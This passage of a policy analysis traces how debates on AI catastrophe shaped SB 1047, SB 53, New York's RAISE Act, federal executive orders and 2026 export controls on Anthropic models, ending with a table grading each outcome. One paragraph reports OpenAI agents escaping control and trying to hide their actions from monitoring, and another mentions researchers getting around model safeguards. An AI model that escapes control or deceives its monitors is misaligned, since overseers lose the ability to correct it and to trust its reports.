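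Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it.

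The analysis opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". It also cites the March 2023 pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement. These documents are not fully independent support for the bill, because one of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the group that published the extinction statement.

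The committee also had an argument that did not depend on forecasts. The bill applied only to very expensive models, and the risk assessments it required broadly matched what developers said they already did. If developers were in fact doing this, compliance would cost little, and even a small chance of preventing mass casualties would justify it. Opponents could reply that assessing risks voluntarily is different from doing so under threat of a lawsuit, especially when nobody has agreed what counts as an unreasonable risk.

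The committee's staff also found a serious problem with the bill's threshold for retraining. The original developer would stay responsible for a model until somebody else had retrained it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the amount that brought a model under the bill. But much less retraining could change how a model behaved. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI said that about 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training. A developer would therefore have had to guarantee the safety of a model that strangers could alter with very little retraining.

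The committee proposed letting a new state body update the computing thresholds from 2027, but that body could not change the $100 million minimum. A model that cost less would stay outside the law, however dangerous it was, unless the legislature acted again.

The state Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to one. On 28 August the Assembly passed it by 41 to nine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). A bill needs at least 41 votes to pass the 80-member chamber, though members may add their votes after the count. The Senate approved the amended bill the next day.

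Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He said in his veto message, quoted by The Hill, that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was right that size is only a rough guide to danger. In 2023, Lord Anderson described to the House of Lords a drug-discovery model that could propose nerve agents, and it was far below any of these thresholds. But that is a reason to regulate some small models as well as large ones, and the veto left both unregulated.

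The industry had fought the bill hard. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the opponents. Newsom's veto message doesn't show how much their opposition influenced him, but his later choices offer some evidence.

### SB 53

As part of the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. In June 2025 it reported growing evidence of severe risks such as "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Wiener's office presented his next bill, SB 53, as a result of that work, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. In *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, campaigners at the Center for AI Safety also called the bill an attempt to codify the group's recommendations.

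The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none when it was a smaller bill, before Wiener added the main duties on developers in July. That vote is therefore poor evidence of how senators felt about catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July version defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people and would have required large developers to get outside audits from 2030. By September, amendments had lowered the threshold to 50 people and removed the audit requirement, so the law covered smaller disasters but required less of companies.

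Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. As the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property.

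The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law requires both the harm and at least one of these routes to it, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them all as if any one were enough. The law also excludes harm from information already publicly accessible (Goodwin, 2025).

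Fifty-one serious injuries could count as a catastrophe under California's definition, even if nobody died. The 2024 Lords committee set its threshold at more than 1,000 deaths. The advantage of California's low threshold is that companies must consider disasters that experts think are fairly likely. But a company could satisfy the law with a detailed assessment of hacking and a few lines on losing control of its models, although losing control could be far worse.

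The law requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state and must not punish employees who warn about dangers. The law makes companies' voluntary promises binding but lets them choose what to promise, so a company can release a dangerous model if it is honest about its plan and follows it.

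Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it covered only very large models, also applies to SB 53. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, its audits and its requirement that companies be able to shut their models down. This suggests that Newsom cared more about the burden on companies than about the neglect of small models. In his defence, a law that only makes companies publish information is less likely to convince people that the models are safe.

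SB 53 passes the test for influence well. The argument over SB 1047 came first, SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and covers similar routes to disaster, and its author, Scott Wiener, credits the group set up after SB 1047 was vetoed. Lobbying is a good explanation for what the law leaves out, but it can't explain why California has a law on catastrophic risk at all. Wiener was also able to keep working on the subject after the veto, and the governor, who belonged to his party, had said publicly what he disliked about SB 1047.

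### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The New York bill would have stopped large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

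The state Senate passed the changes 58 to one in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. They removed the ban on dangerous releases and brought the act much closer to California's law, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as a model for the act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the heaviest duties now depend on a company's revenue. A small company would therefore be exempt from them even if it trained an extremely capable and dangerous model.

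New York went further than California by giving a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write more detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office could make vague duties more precise without another legislative vote, although regulators of banks and insurers will have to learn about AI.

| | SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
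|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Legal | Legal |
| Ability to shut models down | Compulsory | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | None required | None required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the model's development cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
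| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

For a model that cost $100 million to develop, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. A company with billions in revenue could treat a $1 million fine as a business expense, though it might still fear the bad publicity.

It is unclear whether California's reporting rule covered the summer's escapes. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and OpenAI's agents hurt nobody. But the rule also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents did try to hide what they had done. SB 1047 would probably have covered the escapes more easily, because its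 definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

The evidence that New York's legislators influenced the RAISE Act is moderate, and less clear than the evidence for SB 53. They passed their own bill before California had a law, so they deserve credit for the act's existence. But most of its final contents come from California and from the governor's negotiations.

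### Federal attempts to override the states

Both laws could still lose their force. On 11 December 2025 President Trump, who saw state regulation of AI as an obstacle to winning the AI race, signed an executive order meant to discourage it. The order directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete step. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order.

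Congress could override state laws, and several proposals in 2026 would have done so. A draft Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described in September also contained an override. Neither draft became law, and the bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

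The argument for a federal override of state laws is stronger than its association with the industry suggests. Fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and a catastrophe in one state would affect others. But New York copied much of California's law, so the two leading states still have similar rules. A federal law that overrode them without adding duties would also remove the only American statutes written specifically for catastrophic risk from frontier models.

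### Federal action without a statute

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were "covered frontier models".

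Developers of these models could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also specified that this part of it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

Legislators had been discussing tests for frontier models for three years before the order was issued, but the order doesn't meet the other criteria for showing that the debate caused it. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted compulsory tests for several dangers, including loss of control, whereas the order created a voluntary scheme that selects models only by their hacking ability. The scheme might not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but was bad at hacking. The order doesn't credit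 Congress, and Mythos explains its timing. Members of Congress also discussed Mythos at their April roundtable, but they and the president were probably reacting to the same model.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable, a related model open to the public. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the letter to a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards.

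*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the government feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the models. The letter did not address what the models might do on their own. It was also poorly suited to preventing misuse in general, because its terms would have left an American terrorist free to use the models.

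The letter's legal basis was doubtful. The department relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and that it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. They add that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the old opinions, since an unpassed bill shows only what its sponsors believe. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

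On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases, but the letter contained no further details (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was back online by the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

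The export controls on American models also fail the test for whether the debates influenced policy. At a House hearing in June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips, but nobody there proposed them for American models. A rival company's warning and a 2018 law explain the decision much better. Congress contributed mainly by passing that law, long before its members debated AI catastrophe.

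On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that a voluntary scheme is voluntary "in name only" if the government has just punished a company that displeased it. The Center is a progressive think tank that often opposes Trump, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described the limited release as "bad news", so the company did not want it.

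Conner calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to create licensing. They contradicted the impression the order gave but not the promise itself, which limited only what the order authorised, because the department used a different law. The comparison with licensing also makes the government's approach look slightly better than it was. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the rules and usually appeal against a refusal, whereas the administration finished its testing framework in August and refused to publish it.

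In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters in Britain, where Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. An American restriction could explain that decision, but so could commercial reasons.

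An official who can take a dangerous model off the market in a day, as someone who fears AI catastrophe might want, could also block a safe model to punish a company or approve a dangerous one as a favour. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with public disclosure and access to the courts. The bills that would let the government block models therefore have a second justification, since they could limit a power the administration already uses. If one of them passes, the executive's actions in June may have done as much to cause it as any debate about extinction.

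### The outcomes graded

Each outcome falls into one of five grades. "No effect" means no one can trace a policy change to the debate or bill. A promise is a public commitment, and an institution is a body or programme that can study or advise but not compel. A power lets officials force a company to act, and a law is a statute that puts duties on developers.

Some grades are debatable. In the EU, for example, ChatGPT's success explains the duties on general-purpose models at least as well as members' few remarks about extinction.

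| Country | Debate or bill | Outcome | Evidence that debate caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Senate hearings, 2023–24 | No effect | None |
| United States | Senate forums and roadmap, 2023–24 | A promise | Strong: the same senators ran the forums and wrote the roadmap |
| United States | House hearing on China, June 2025 | No effect | Weak: one member later sponsored bills, but the 2026 incidents may explain them |
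| United States | Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the bills of 2026 | No effect so far | None |
| United States | Executive order and testing framework, 2026 | An institution | Weak: Mythos explains the timing |
| United States | Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | A power | Weak: a company's warning and an older law explain them |
| California | SB 1047, 2024 | An institution: the governor's expert group | Strong |
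| California | SB 53, 2025 | A law | Strong |
| New York | RAISE Act, 2025–26 | A law, from January 2027 | Moderate: much of the text follows California's |
| Britain | Debates and inquiries of 2023 | An institution: the AI Safety Institute | Weak: the prime minister had already begun the work |
| Britain | Lords committee report and Labour manifesto, 2024 | A promise | Weak: similar remedies, but no known link |
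| Britain | Debates of December 2025 to February 2026 | No effect | None |
| Britain | Kill-switch amendment and Sobel's bill, 2026 | No effect | None |
| Britain | Commons committee report and Burnham's principles, November 2026 | A promise | Moderate: two principles match the report, but the AI Security Institute had also just warned Burnham |
| European Union | AI Act debates, 2023–24 | A law | Moderate for the duties on powerful models; weak for the wording on loss of control |
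| Canada | Bill C-27 and committee hearings, 2022–26 | No effect | None |
| Australia | Senate committee report, 2024 | An institution: a new AI safety institute | Weak: the committee had asked for a law |
| Sweden | Little parliamentary debate | No effect | None |
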